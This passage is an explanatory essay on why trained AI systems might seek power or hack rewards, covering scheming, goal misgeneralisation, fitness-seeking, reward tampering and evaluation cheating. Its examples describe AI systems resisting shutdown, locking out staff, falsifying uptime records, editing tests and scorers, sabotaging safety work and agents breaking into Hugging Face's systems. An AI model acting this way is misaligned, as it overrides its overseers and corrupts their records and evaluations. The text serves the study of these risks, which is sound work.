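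The same comparison can lead the server system to the opposite choice. If it accepts the week off, it loses five hours of uptime. Suppose the staff will remove it permanently if it tries to block the login and fails, and that it would then lose 100 hours. Blocking is better only if it has more than a 95 per cent chance of working. If training has also given the system a dislike of disobeying staff that outweighs five hours of uptime, it won't block the login even when success is certain. The five conditions can therefore give a system a reason to protect itself without making this its best choice.

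Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, because customers want AI systems that can run a company or complete a week-long project. He finds the incentive prerequisites much less certain. He says the traditional argument for them assumes a system so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system would run little risk of failing and could probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so even a small benefit from taking over could be enough to make it try. He finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent system could reach this position, but he thinks people should try to prevent this and may well succeed.

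Short of that extreme, designers can change a system's goals, what it can do, or both. Carlsmith compares this to how societies prevent crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. He also warns that designers can give a system a long horizon by accident. They might train it to be harmless and expect this to restrain it, but if it learns to minimise harm whenever it occurs, including in the distant future, part of its motivation has no time limit.

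## Whether the training objective becomes the system's own goal

The five conditions apply to whatever objective guides a system's choices. In the examples so far, that objective was the one the company wrote. But a network trained on uptime may not pursue uptime, because training uses the reward only to adjust the network's parameters. It might steer towards uptime, the reward itself, or something that happened to accompany both in the simulator. It might also have no goal in any useful sense.

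### What a reward does to a network

In the simulated day with the failing database, restarting at 14:00 led to more good hours than average, so training made restarts more probable after similar logs. The network didn't need to represent the reward for this to happen. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, builds a general argument on this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

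He imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the AI does this, its network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so each press strengthens computations about those things. Suppose the AI later learns that the button changes its parameters. It could press the button itself, but its choices still come from the computations about rubbish, and pressing the button puts no rubbish in the bin. Like the realistic chess agent, it may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could turn it into an agent that no longer cares about rubbish.

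Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. People often argue that training must produce such agents because it selects for high reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as the green light in the server example. Evolution selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

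Some theorems prove that certain reinforcement-learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Reward can't reinforce an action the AI never tries, just as a person doesn't become addicted to a drug they have never taken, however rewarding it would be.

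The essay covers policy-gradient methods. Turner does expect intelligent agents to develop some weaker interest in reward, though, and he accepts that if an agent is already thinking about reward when it earns some, training can strengthen those thoughts. This exception matters for language models, which learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. If a model reasons that the grader checks only the final output and then scores well, training may reinforce that reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case.

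*Two notions of a goal*, a forum post responding to Turner, distinguishes the states an agent steers towards from the success metrics that shape it. After training ends, a network still steers towards states, but the metrics no longer shape it. People keep learning while they act, so both processes happen at once, which may be why the two notions are easy to confuse.

### Networks that search for plans

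*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, but the cap has no goal of its own. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly.

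Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameters. If it produces a network that also searches, that network is called a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and the objective it uses in its search is called a mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective led to good results in training, not one that programmers wrote. Making it match the written objective is the inner alignment problem, and making the written objective match what the designers want is the outer alignment problem.

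In March, a server network that has learned only habits will block the staff's login only if something similar earned reward in training. A network that searches for plans, however, could work out that plan on the day it reads the message. Hubinger and colleagues say that researchers understand very poorly when training produces networks that search for plans.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) use a looser test that doesn't require an explicit search. Under this test, a network plans towards a goal if it represents outcomes it could influence and which plans lead to them, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. They cite some evidence for parts of this, such as neurons in a game-playing network that respond when an opponent takes the agent's flag, but they consider it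 an open question how much existing networks plan in this way.

Improving a network's knowledge of the world can make it more dangerous if its goal is wrong. For example, a server system may be more likely to stop a shutdown if it predicts staff behaviour well.

### An agent that ran past the coin

A network can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave agents a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to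 the end.

This is goal misgeneralisation. The agent's abilities carry over to the new situation, but it uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would have failed differently, because its abilities wouldn't have carried over.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes by accident, so the raw success rate can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

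More varied training largely fixed the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. This remedy is easy to apply if designers know which feature is misleading the network. The company would think of breaking the green light on the control panel during training only if it already suspected that its system was following the light.

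A second game from Langosco and colleagues is more relevant to instrumental goals, because the agent learned to pursue a means to reward as if it were the goal. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed its reward.

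Ngo and colleagues suggest that the same could happen with resources in general, because many real tasks require them. If extra machines always helped in the company's simulator, the server system might learn to rent machines even when it had no use for them. Bostrom derives resource-gathering from a long-term final goal, but a system that had learned to value resources directly wouldn't need such a goal. However, the evidence for this comes from small networks in arcade games and doesn't show how often large language models make the same mistake.

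### Rival predictions about systems trained on long tasks

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) considers what goals a much more capable system might end up pursuing. The system is Agent-3, an imagined AI that can do weeks of research engineering on its own and was trained mostly on shorter, automatically scored tasks. Three forecasters, including Kokotajlo, estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in its behaviour. Their estimates can add up to more than 100 per cent because a system may have several goals.

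| Possible goal | Why training might produce it | Why it might not | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' written specification | Graders score behaviour against it | Graders may reward the appearance of honesty | 5–40% |
| What the developers intended | The system can understand intentions | It may understand them without adopting them | 15–40% |
| A distorted version of either | Some parts are easier to train than others | A misaligned system may not think in these terms at all | 40–70% |
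| Reward | Trying to get reward may be the best way to get it | Most people aren't obsessed with their own reinforcement | 5–50% |
| Things that accompany reward, such as resources | Many of them would lead to high scores | The intended goals would also lead to high scores | 50–80% |
| Something else | Training text or moral reasoning might supply it | It is hard to say why any particular goal would arise | 50–90% |

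These are guesses by people who describe themselves as extremely uncertain, but they show that informed people disagree most about reward.

All three forecasters also gave context-dependent goals at least an 80 per cent chance. The server system might obey an explicit rule against locking out staff, but do whatever raises uptime when the rules are vague. It would then leave the login alone in March, but might still exaggerate the risk of an outage in a report.

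### Seeking reward, or seeking to be deployed

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take several similar motives seriously. It calls these motives fitness-seeking because a system with any of them aims to do well in the process that selects its behaviour. One system might want high reward over the whole episode, while another might care only about the return that training assigns to its present action. A third might want to be the version that developers deploy, even if that means giving up reward.

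These motives lead to different behaviour in March. If the server system wants reward for the current episode and treats each day as an episode, it has no reason to prevent a shutdown weeks away. If it treats the whole deployment as one episode, it has much the same incentive to prevent the shutdown as a system that cares about uptime, but it would also falsify the uptime records if they determined its reward. A system that wants to be deployed might not resist the week-long shutdown, because resisting could lead the staff to replace it.

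Redwood describes an "honest test" for reward-seeking, in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that pursues only immediate reward should accept, even if it then loses any chance of deployment, but one that aims to be deployed should decline. Because systems that seek deployment can pass the test, developers who keep retraining the ones that fail may end up with a system that behaves well in order to be selected. The test also works only if the AI believes the offer.

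Fitness-seekers differ from what Carlsmith calls schemers, which perform well in training to gain power later. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its long-term goal and check whether another strategy would serve it better. Redwood suggests that training might gradually remove this extra reasoning if it never affects what the system does. That would make fitness-seekers more likely than schemers, but nobody has established that training works this way.

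Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that misbehaviour in current models increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. For example, models write the expected answers to tests directly into their code or play down problems in their work. Fitness-seeking could explain this behaviour, but a model might also do these things because it wants to pass the tests or because the trick worked in training. We can't tell which explanation is right from the behaviour alone.

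Redwood also warns that short-term motives may not last. One copy of the server system might adopt a long-term aim while working on an unusually ambitious task and record it in notes that the other copies read. The aim could then spread even if it arose only once. A company that tested the system before deployment wouldn't foresee this, because the system really did have short-term motives then.

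### Two ways a goal could outlast the episode

Carlsmith describes two ways training could produce a goal that extends beyond the incentivised episode, the period over which training directly pressures a system to care about consequences. In the first, the goal arises without the system thinking about training. For example, an agent rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes might learn to want coins in those ten minutes or coins for all time. Both goals could earn the same reward, so something other than reward would have to determine which one it learns.

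When several goals fit the training equally well, a network may learn the simplest one. "Keep the website up" may be easier to represent than "keep the website up until midnight". Ngo and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. They suggest that a goal with fewer restrictions can be simpler to learn, and that a goal of following instructions might likewise extend to much longer tasks.

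Training pushes against a long-term goal when that goal lowers reward within the episode. Suppose each episode is a simulated day and the reward is the number of hours a website is up. A repair at 23:00 would take the site down for an hour but prevent five hours of downtime the next day. A system whose goal is only that day's uptime skips the repair and earns 24, while one whose goal is all future uptime makes the repair and earns 23. Training would favour the first. If no such choice ever comes up, both systems earn 24 and training favours neither. Carlsmith therefore suggests that developers search for situations in which a long-term goal would lower the reward.

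On the second route, training gives the system a long-term goal because having one improves its performance. This works only if the system already understands that it is in training. Almost any long-term goal could then give it a reason to score well, because a high score might protect the goal from change or help the system gain power later. Gradient descent might therefore move a mediocre system towards a long-term goal.

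The main difficulty with giving a system a long-term goal through gradient descent is that each tiny change has to improve the reward, and half of a long-term goal may not motivate the system to do anything. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but doesn't think it rules this out, since people have made similar arguments that eyes couldn't have evolved. He also expects real networks to have messy goals that are hard to separate from their skills, which would make it harder for training to replace one goal with another.

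In 2023, Carlsmith put the overall chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and is trained with standard methods on varied long tasks. He expects goals that outlast the training episode to be more likely when developers train for long-term results, even if the episodes are short. For example, a manager could reward each decision for the long-term profit she expects from it, and the best way for the system to earn her approval might be to aim at long-term profit.

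### Whether long tasks require something like wanting

Some researchers argue that to succeed on long tasks, a system has to want something, whatever that turns out to be. For example, a company might ask its system to move all its data to a new provider over three weeks. During that time, disks might fail, a supplier might change its prices, and a program might not work on the new machines. If the system changes its aim whenever something goes wrong, it will never finish. To succeed reliably, it has to find a way round each problem and return to the same target, and this pattern of behaviour is all these researchers mean by wanting.

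The argument doesn't assume that the system pursues its written objective. Humans became good at finding food, friends and partners because these helped them have descendants, but they later invented contraception, which lets them have sex without having children. An AI system could likewise learn to overcome obstacles while pursuing a mixture of things that accompanied reward in training. If staff then tried to switch it off, it might treat the shutdown as another obstacle to overcome.

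The first part is hard to dispute because it nearly describes what succeeding at a long task involves. The last part needs more support. A builder can be stubborn about finishing a house and still stop when the owner cancels the contract. Similarly, if the system's target is to move the data unless the staff tell it to stop, an order to stop isn't an obstacle to that target. Long tasks require persistence, but that persistence could end with the task or with an instruction. Whether it does depends on which target the system learns in training.

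A more recent version of the argument names three features of training that should make language models pursue outcomes more strongly:

- **The share of reinforcement learning.** Predicting text doesn't reward a model for the effects of its output, so a model that spends more of its training on reinforcement learning has more reason to take those effects into account.
- **The length of the tasks.** On a very short task an action has few later effects to exploit, but over weeks its later effects can matter more than anything else about it.
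- **The generality of the problem-solving.** A model trained only to pass coding tests might learn tricks that work only for code, while one that has to solve many kinds of problem might learn to work towards outcomes in general.

Developers can change each of these features, so researchers could test the argument by varying one and holding the others fixed. If models became more inclined to gather access or resist interruption as tasks grew longer, that would be good evidence for the argument.

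One objection to both arguments is that a language model's character may come mostly from pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. This stage teaches the model to imitate many kinds of people, and later training selects one character, usually a helpful assistant, that it plays in most situations. Reinforcement learning then starts with a model that already behaves in recognisably human ways. It may do little to remove that character's decency, since a considerate model can still solve mathematics problems. In the recent version of the argument, this starting point gives some protection, but developers will override it with further training because systems that pursue outcomes are more useful.

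The character a model gets from pretraining isn't always safe either. Kokotajlo points out that a model might take its idea of how an AI behaves from science fiction. He cites a preliminary result in which training a model on documents about reward hacking, without rewarding it for the behaviour, made it more likely to hack its reward.

### What a model learns from cheating

In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported an experiment that combined the two influences. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's real training programme. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that the training hadn't rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage work on AI safety.

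In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. Training rewarded the same tricks in both versions, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. One explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to act like the kind of character that would do so, while a model with permission to cheat doesn't.

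The researchers had supplied the information about cheating, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The technique, known as inoculation prompting, does give developers a way to influence what a model learns from a flawed reward before they have found the flaw. Redwood lists it among the ways to make fitness-seeking less likely.

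## Misspecified rewards and the strategies they produce

A system can exploit a flawed reward without planning far ahead. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for getting closer to the finish. The program learned to circle through three targets that kept reappearing, which earned more points than finishing the race. It could collect points indefinitely, but each lap earned them within seconds and needed no preparation.

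In another early case, from 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Several researchers have found that programs playing the Atari game *Road Runner* let their character die near the end of the first level so that they can play it again. This takes slightly more foresight, because dying earns no points by itself and raises the score only when the program repeats the level and collects more points.

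### One step or several

Reward hacking is single-step if one action is enough and multi-step if it takes at least two. Suppose the company calculates the server system's reward from monitoring records. If the system can already edit those records, it can raise its reward with one command that deletes the record of an outage. If it can't, it needs two steps. On Monday it asks for permission to edit the records, which delays a repair and reduces uptime by an hour. On Friday it uses that permission to delete the record of a five-hour outage.

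A myopic system has no reason to make Monday's request, because the request reduces that day's reward by 1 and brings none until later. If the system instead counts future reward, with one step per day and γ = 0.9, the request has a value of −1 + 0.9⁴ × 5, or about 2.3. Shortening the horizon can therefore remove the incentive for the two-step hack but not for the single command. MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, is based on this difference.

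Multi-step hacks are harder to find by trial and error than single-step ones. If a hack takes two moves, and an untrained network makes each in one run out of 100, independently of the other, it makes both in only one run out of 10,000, so training may never reinforce the combination. A system that can plan might work out the combination without having tried it.

The two-step hack also gives the system a reason to influence staff between Monday and Friday. If they decide on Wednesday to withdraw the permission, the system will lose the five hours it expected to gain on Friday unless it talks them out of it. A system that can erase outages with one command has no such reason.

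The classification depends on what counts as a step. The *CoastRunners* boat needs many small steering movements to reach a target, but if a step is a whole lap, each step brings its own reward.

### Flaws that only capable agents exploit

A reward can look sound until an agent becomes capable enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine flawed rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each flawed reward, then scored them on a "true" reward representing what the designers wanted.

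Some of the flawed rewards included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, for example by penalizing lane changes too little. Others replaced one measure with another that seemed equivalent, or measured traffic on only part of the road.

In one traffic task, the true reward favoured short journeys, but the agents earned reward for a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car from a slip road onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there.

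Some made-up numbers show how this raises the reward. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 28 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 30 and it travels at 0, so the average speed rises to 28.6. Over a three-kilometre journey, the 20 drivers each save about seven seconds, but if the stopped car takes 1,000 seconds including its wait, the average journey takes 143 seconds instead of 107.

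Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a lower true reward as the networks grew, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt. Pan and his co-authors call these abrupt drops phase transitions, because the agent switches to a different strategy at a certain network size. The car example gives one reason to expect this. Merging and stopping are separate strategies, and once a network can carry out the better-scoring one, training does not favor a compromise between them.

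The change is hard to predict from earlier results. In most cases the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated, so a designer who compared them would have found little wrong. When Pan and colleagues gave agents finer control over a car's acceleration, the flawed reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell, so watching the training score would not have revealed the problem. The researchers suggest comparing each new agent's behaviour with that of a trusted agent of moderate ability, and published a set of test cases for methods that do this.

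Some of the failures needed foresight. When the reward for COVID policy ignored political cost, larger networks tightened the rules early, before intensive-care wards showed signs of trouble. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The strategy scored worse on the true reward because people may not accept restrictions when they can't see the reason for them. Whether it was a failure depends on how much weight political cost deserves.

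The other four flawed rewards caused no such drop as the networks grew. In *Riverraid*, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also did better on the game's own score because they flew further. Some agents found a bug that kept the plane from moving, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting. All of these agents were small by present standards, and none could influence its own training or an off switch. The experiments therefore suggest that capability exposes flaws in a reward, but not that it leads agents to protect themselves.

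### Neglecting what the reward leaves out

A system often exploits a flawed reward just by neglecting what the reward doesn't measure. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt an economic model of employees who do several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. In their version, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities and is motivated partly by what the evaluators score and partly by what the designers want.

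Suppose the server system has 100 hours to divide between uptime and writing clear notes that would let staff take over. The company values both equally, and the value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the best division is 50 hours each. Now suppose the company scores only uptime. If half of the system's motivation follows the score and the rest follows what the company values, the system spends 80 hours on uptime and 20 on notes, and the total value is 5 per cent below its maximum. If nine-tenths of its motivation follows the score, it spends 99 hours on uptime and one on notes, and the total value is 23 per cent below its maximum.

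Wang and Huang conclude that developers can't patch reward hacking as they would a bug, because no evaluation covers everything. But they assume that the agent gives unmeasured qualities less weight than the designers do, and its neglect of those qualities follows almost directly from this assumption. The size of the loss depends on the size of this difference in weight, which their proof doesn't specify.

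They also argue that the problem grows as an agent gets more tools, because tools can interact. If each tool and each pair of tools needs one check, an agent with 4 tools needs 4 + 6 = 10 checks, and one with 40 needs 40 + 780 = 820. A company that can run only two checks per tool covers 80 per cent in the first case and about 10 per cent in the second. These figures count possible problems, however, and most of the unchecked pairs may hardly matter.

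*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts language models' reward hacks by what the model exploits. At the simplest level, a model writes longer or more flattering answers because raters tend to prefer them. It may also invent a chain of reasoning for an answer it guessed, exploit weaknesses in the person or program grading it, or change the tests and records that the grade depends on. The survey presents these as an escalation, but the later hacks don't necessarily involve more planning, because rewriting a test can take one command, while flattering a user may go on for months.

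Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent will stop gaming its evaluation and start damaging it. They analyze this only partially. A more detailed argument for a similar conclusion appeared four years earlier.

### Taking control of the reward

An agent's reward usually comes from a physical process in which a sensor or a person reports on the world and a program turns the report into a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent seeking reward may therefore have an incentive to alter the program or its output. It compares this to people taking drugs and to a 1954 experiment in which scientists put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains.

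Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably try to interfere with how its reward is provided. In their main example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, that its reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on the number the camera sees. If the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera, only the second hypothesis predicts a high reward.

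The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, so it will think of the one about the camera.
2. When the agent is uncertain, it weighs the benefit of learning more against the cost, and acts on the result.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis about the box.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
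5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to try the card, and the reward then matches what the camera sees. No observation could have refuted the hypothesis about the camera, because the agent learns about its goal only through reward. It therefore stops trying to improve the world and tries to control what the camera sees.

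The card is enough if the agent counts reward only over an afternoon, but an agent that counts reward over many years has to stop anyone from removing the card. If there is a one in 1,000 chance each day that someone removes it, the card has a 69 per cent chance of lasting a year and less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting ten. The agent can always raise these odds by guarding the camera better. The last two assumptions imply that it could find a way to keep control and that people who tried to stop it would lose. In an article for The Decoder, a technology news site, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

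This is the most demanding of all reward hacks, because the agent has to keep acting for as long as it wants reward. It also makes any objective open-ended. Even an agent rewarded for a task as limited as sorting a list has the same reason to guard the camera if it plans over a long period and has learned to pursue the reward itself.

The assumption about built-in preferences is among the most doubtful. People care about their children, not about the light that reaches their eyes when they look at them. A trained network might likewise learn a goal about the world because that goal was easier to learn. Turner raises a broader doubt by arguing that reward strengthens computations without necessarily becoming the goal. A network that steers towards getting rubbish into bins isn't trying to work out what its reward depends on. But the original argument still applies to any agent that treats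 reward as evidence of what it should achieve and plans accordingly, even if reward isn't its deepest motive.

The assumptions about the agent's abilities describe an extremely capable system. They don't apply to a chess program that can only output moves, and they are hard to test on any existing system. The paper discusses several ways to avoid the problem, including myopia, imitation and quantilization, but Cohen and colleagues have concerns about each.

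### How much information a safe reward needs

Designers might hope to avoid all this by writing a better reward. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the designers' wishes it would have to contain. Their theorem assumes that the designers fix the reward in advance and that a very capable agent then learns how the world works and maximises that reward. If the result is to avoid catastrophe on average, then

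I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r* | The true reward: how good the designers would consider each outcome, from −1 to 1 |
| r̂ | The proxy reward, which the agent maximises |
| I(r*; r̂) | The mutual information: how many bits of information about r* the proxy contains |
| V† | The safety threshold: an average true reward below this counts as a catastrophe |
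| V̄ | The average true reward if the agent maximises the best proxy that designers could choose without any information about r* or the world |
| σ̄ | The standard deviation of the true reward in that same case |
| p | The largest expected attainability of any outcome |
| Bern(x) | A coin that lands heads with probability x |
| KL | The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are |

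The expected attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knew the world could bring it about, averaged over all the ways the world might be. For two coins, the divergence in bits is

KL( Bern(a) ‖ Bern(b) ) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The threshold V† must lie between V̄ + σ̄/2 and the value of the best policy that uses no information. The paper illustrates this range with a humanoid robot. If its network is untrained, it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. If it is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary reward, it may rearrange the world into something nobody would want.

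Suppose V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p is one in a million. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Dividing by p gives about 2.3 million bits.

This is only about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel stored as plain text. A person who chooses the better of two outcomes provides at most one bit of information, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million such choices if they had no other source. That would be expensive but not impossible, and much of the information might come from a network that had already learned about human preferences from text.

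| V̄ + σ̄/2 | p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million bits |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 1 million | 5.6 million bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 billion bits |

Dividing V̄ + σ̄/2 by 100 raises the minimum by a factor of only about 2.4, while dividing p by 1,000 raises it by a factor of 1,000. So the attainability of outcomes matters most in these examples.

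The reason is that the designers don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the possible outcomes fall into a million groups and the agent later discovers that it can reach only one group, it will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designers can't tell which group that will be, so the proxy must give the highest reward to a safe outcome in every group. Raising the chance of a safe top choice from 1 per cent to 50 per cent takes about 2.3 bits per group, or about 2.3 million bits in total.

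Marklund and colleagues think the numbers would be far larger in practice. In their example, an electricity company uses an AI agent to maintain the software for its grid, and an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe. Specifying one safe record might take terabytes of data, and the designers might need to specify millions or billions of records because any particular one is unlikely to be attainable.

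The paper also describes how the agent could fail. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated tests. Because most outages happen when sensors trigger a protective shutdown, the agent loosens the safety limits, then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. This is a multi-step hack if failing the tests would lose more reward than avoiding outages would gain, because then neither change increases the reward by itself. The designers could forbid this hack once they had thought of it, but the paper argues that they can't list all the others.

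### Testing the independence assumptions

The proof assumes that what the designers want is independent of which results the agent can achieve. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. This second assumption is clearly false when outcomes are complete records of what happened. Two possible records of a year on the company's servers could differ only in the spelling of one log message, and nobody would need to judge them separately.

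A second theorem relaxes this assumption by dividing the outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the largest expected attainability of any group.

A group such as "the website stays up and staff can step in whenever they like" contains an enormous number of possible records. An agent might be able to reach some member of the group in 90 per cent of the ways the world could be, even if any single record is almost unreachable. With p = 0.9, the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.6 bits.

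Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping is unlikely to help this much because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the agent can reach either every member of a group or none of them. If each of its actions also has only one possible result, a group is as attainable as a single outcome. But this conclusion depends mostly on the extra assumption that results are certain. If the agent instead has an independent one in a million chance of reaching each of a group's 1,000 members, its chance of reaching at least one is about one in 1,000. The minimum is then a thousand times smaller.

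The theorem is best read as showing that a fixed reward would be dangerous if the designers' wishes varied unpredictably from one kind of outcome to another and the designers couldn't foresee which kinds the agent would be able to reach. It doesn't establish that real tasks meet these conditions. A low minimum isn't reassuring either, because a proxy can contain plenty of information about what people want and still be wrong about the outcome the agent chooses.

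The theorem also assumes an agent that maximises its proxy, and the paper leaves open whether a network deployed with fixed parameters would do so. The model doesn't represent the agent's own operation, so a catastrophe in this sense needn't involve an agent that resists shutdown.

### Why weaker optimisation can help

The same paper proves that a poor proxy can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too strongly. The agent starts from a base distribution over policies and then chooses new probabilities that maximise

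λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the base distribution)

Here λ is the strength of optimisation. This has the same form as the penalty that keeps a language model close to its predictive base policy, with λ in place of 1/β. The solution multiplies each policy's base probability by e to the power of λ times its proxy reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

For example, suppose the server system has a one in a million chance of locking out the staff, and otherwise chooses careless or careful maintenance with equal probability. The true values of careless maintenance, careful maintenance and locking out the staff are 0.3, 0.7 and 0, but their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 10.

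| λ | Chance of locking out staff | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.007% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 21% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.04 |

At first, stronger optimisation mainly makes the system choose careful maintenance over careless maintenance, and the proxy ranks these two correctly. The proxy's mistake hardly matters because the system rarely locks anyone out. As λ grows, the very high proxy reward for a lockout outweighs its low starting probability. The collapse is abrupt, like the sudden changes in the traffic experiments, even though λ rises in equal steps.

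Marklund and colleagues call their result Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can provide, some proxy and some value of λ above zero give a better outcome than using no information, as long as some of the starting policies are better than others. The theorem proves that such a combination exists, but designers would still have to find it. In the example, they would need to stop near λ = 1, but they couldn't tell this from the proxy reward because it keeps rising. A lower limit would be safer but would give up some of the benefit.

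The designers could also keep correcting the reward while the agent works. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that they finalize the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. If the agent can ask them about an unfamiliar outcome when it becomes attainable, they don't have to judge a million possibilities in advance.

### Cheating on current evaluations

Reward hacking now affects attempts to measure what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and said that its figures weren't robust.

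Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves 45 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 35. If the testers count cheating as failure, its success rate is 45 per cent and its time horizon is below eight hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 65 per cent and the horizon is above eight hours. If they leave out the 20 tasks it cheated on, the rate is 56 per cent. The model might have been able to solve some of those 20 honestly, so none of these methods is clearly the right way to measure its ability.

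Such cheating doesn't require a long plan. METR reported in 2025 that some models changed the scoring code or looked for a stored answer and returned it, and a model may be able to do either with very few commands.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The report concludes that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing the answers, though some accounts say the aim was to get the solution to one of the test tasks.

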